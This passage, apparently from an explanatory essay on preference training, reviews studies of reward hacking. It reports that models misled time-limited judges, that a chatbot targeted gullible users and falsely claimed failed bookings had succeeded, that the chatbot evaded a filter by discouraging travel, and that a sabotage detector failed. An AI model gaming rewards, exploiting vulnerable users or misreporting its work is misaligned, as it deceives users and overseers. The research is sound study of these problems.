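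Nothing in the experiment requires that the models intended to deceive, though the paper's title can suggest it. PPO made high-scoring outputs more common, and errors that were hard to see scored as well as correct answers. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of the flawed rewards, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that the reward, not PPO itself, was at fault.

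The three-minute limit probably made the effect larger, because it is short for a passage of that length. Experts with a whole day might have caught most of the errors. But many annotators also work to deadlines, and users often spend less than three minutes reading an answer. The models date from 2023, and the researchers did not test larger ones. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to notice.

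A technique for detecting deliberately sabotaged code by examining a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on the models in this study. It had separated good from bad programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a secret signal.

The experiment may explain two observations from real use. Voters on Chatbot Arena favour models that are only slightly more factual than others, and open-source projects that adopted Cursor ended up with more complex code. In both cases, people approved output without checking everything that mattered. Other causes are possible, since nobody has compared versions of those products with and without preference training and checked the results for errors.

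### Different treatment for different users

A model usually knows little about its annotators, so training can only encourage tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal much about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their feedback can get the highest ratings by treating them differently. When Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, 2 per cent of whom were gullible, it encouraged harmful desires only in those users.

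They also tested situations in which feedback is misleading because users cannot see everything that happened. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to discourage the user from travelling. Any user who cannot see an error may reward a false report of success, not only a vulnerable minority.

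As one of two remedies, the researchers mixed examples from standard safety datasets into the training data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a company relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, using a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale. In another version, the removed conversations served as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter was much worse at detecting this, because advice to reconsider a trip can be reasonable.

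The simulation limits these findings. A Llama 3 model played most of the users, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background details hinting that some of them were gullible or over-dependent. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit hints, but it still requires that some users reward harmful answers and can be recognized from their conversations. The study shows that a few rounds of fairly simple training can teach a safety-trained model to identify and exploit such users, if they exist. Only companies with the data can check whether real ratings contain the same pattern.

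The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though these too date from 2024. The OpenAI update of April 2025 is not a clear example of targeting, because that model flattered users so widely that it was publicly mocked. Composer's broken tool calls are more like the booking task, since in both the policy learned to avoid the low score it would have received for failing honestly. Unlike the simulated users, though, Cursor could see the tool calls in its logs.

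### Less varied answers

Preference training can make a model's answers to the same request more alike. The KL-penalised objective favours this directly, since giving high-reward answers more probability leaves less for the rest. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes models trained with RLHF as generalising impressively to new prompts while concentrating on a narrow range of likely answers. It adds that they may lose calibration, meaning the probabilities they assign no longer match how often they are right. Sharma and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that the choice of algorithm affects both diversity and generalisation.

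More recent work shows that reinforcement learning is not solely responsible for either effect. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much the wording of answers to the same prompt varied after each stage of training. Averaged over eight datasets, the score fell from 1.02 for the base model to 0.92 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.91 after DPO and 0.88 for the finished model. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 70 per cent of the loss. On one set of news summaries, though, most of the loss occurred during DPO. A version of the model trained to reason before answering lost hardly any variety. The measure counts distinct phrases, so it would rate answers as varied even if they made the same point in different words.

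*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) similarly found that supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning, or better, on a set of decision-making tasks when the training prompts varied and the examples included worked reasoning. Earlier work had suggested that supervised fine-tuning memorises its examples while reinforcement learning transfers to new situations, but the usual comparison may have given supervised fine-tuning unusually repetitive data. The tasks in the 2025 paper had clear solutions, and the result may not extend to open-ended requests, where answers can be judged only by people's preferences.

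Some theory supports the claim that RLHF generalises. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved an upper bound on the gap between a policy's performance in training and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features of prompts and answers. Over-optimisation is most likely where the data lack that coverage, so the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' findings.

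Developers can recover some variety by rewarding it. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) added a novelty bonus to PPO. On summaries, this raised diversity over ordinary PPO by 18 per cent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 14 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one, with little loss of quality. Users may not notice or want the difference. Someone asking for a capital city needs only one answer, though an advertiser probably wants an ad unlike its competitors'. Lost diversity could also help a verbal habit become common, such as the mentions of goblins by OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not report measuring diversity.

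### Repairing a faulty reward

Fresh comparisons are the remedy with the best support from both theory and practice. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to training that covers the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the rounds behave alike, the true gain increases by βd log k. In the earlier example, with β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, splitting the training into two rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. The formula cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The direction of the predicted effect matches Anthropic's finding that comparisons from several rounds produced a better policy.

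Collecting new comparisons does not correct a mistake that the judges keep making. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the judges would have approved many of the same false arguments in another round of three-minute judgements.

An ensemble, in which several reward models score each answer, has a similar limit. If one model happens to overrate a strange phrase, the other models' scores can offset the error. But all the models will overrate length if the people who supplied the data did. Wen and colleagues used two quite different reward models for question answering, and training with either one led people to approve more wrong answers, so averaging the two might have done little better.

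Many companies write part of the reward by hand, and these rules need a different kind of repair. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a hand-written reward from people's preferences. They train a policy on the current reward, show people its behaviour beside that of a trusted older policy, and ask which is better. The method leaves the written reward alone where it agrees with people's choices, and where it disagrees, mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected. On simulated control problems, this needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

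Cursor did something similar by hand when it corrected Composer's reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test their method on language models, so its value for a product like Composer is unknown. The method would also need people who can recognise the bad behaviour when they see it beside something better. A failed tool call is easy to recognise, but an invented statistic in a persuasive argument is much harder to spot.
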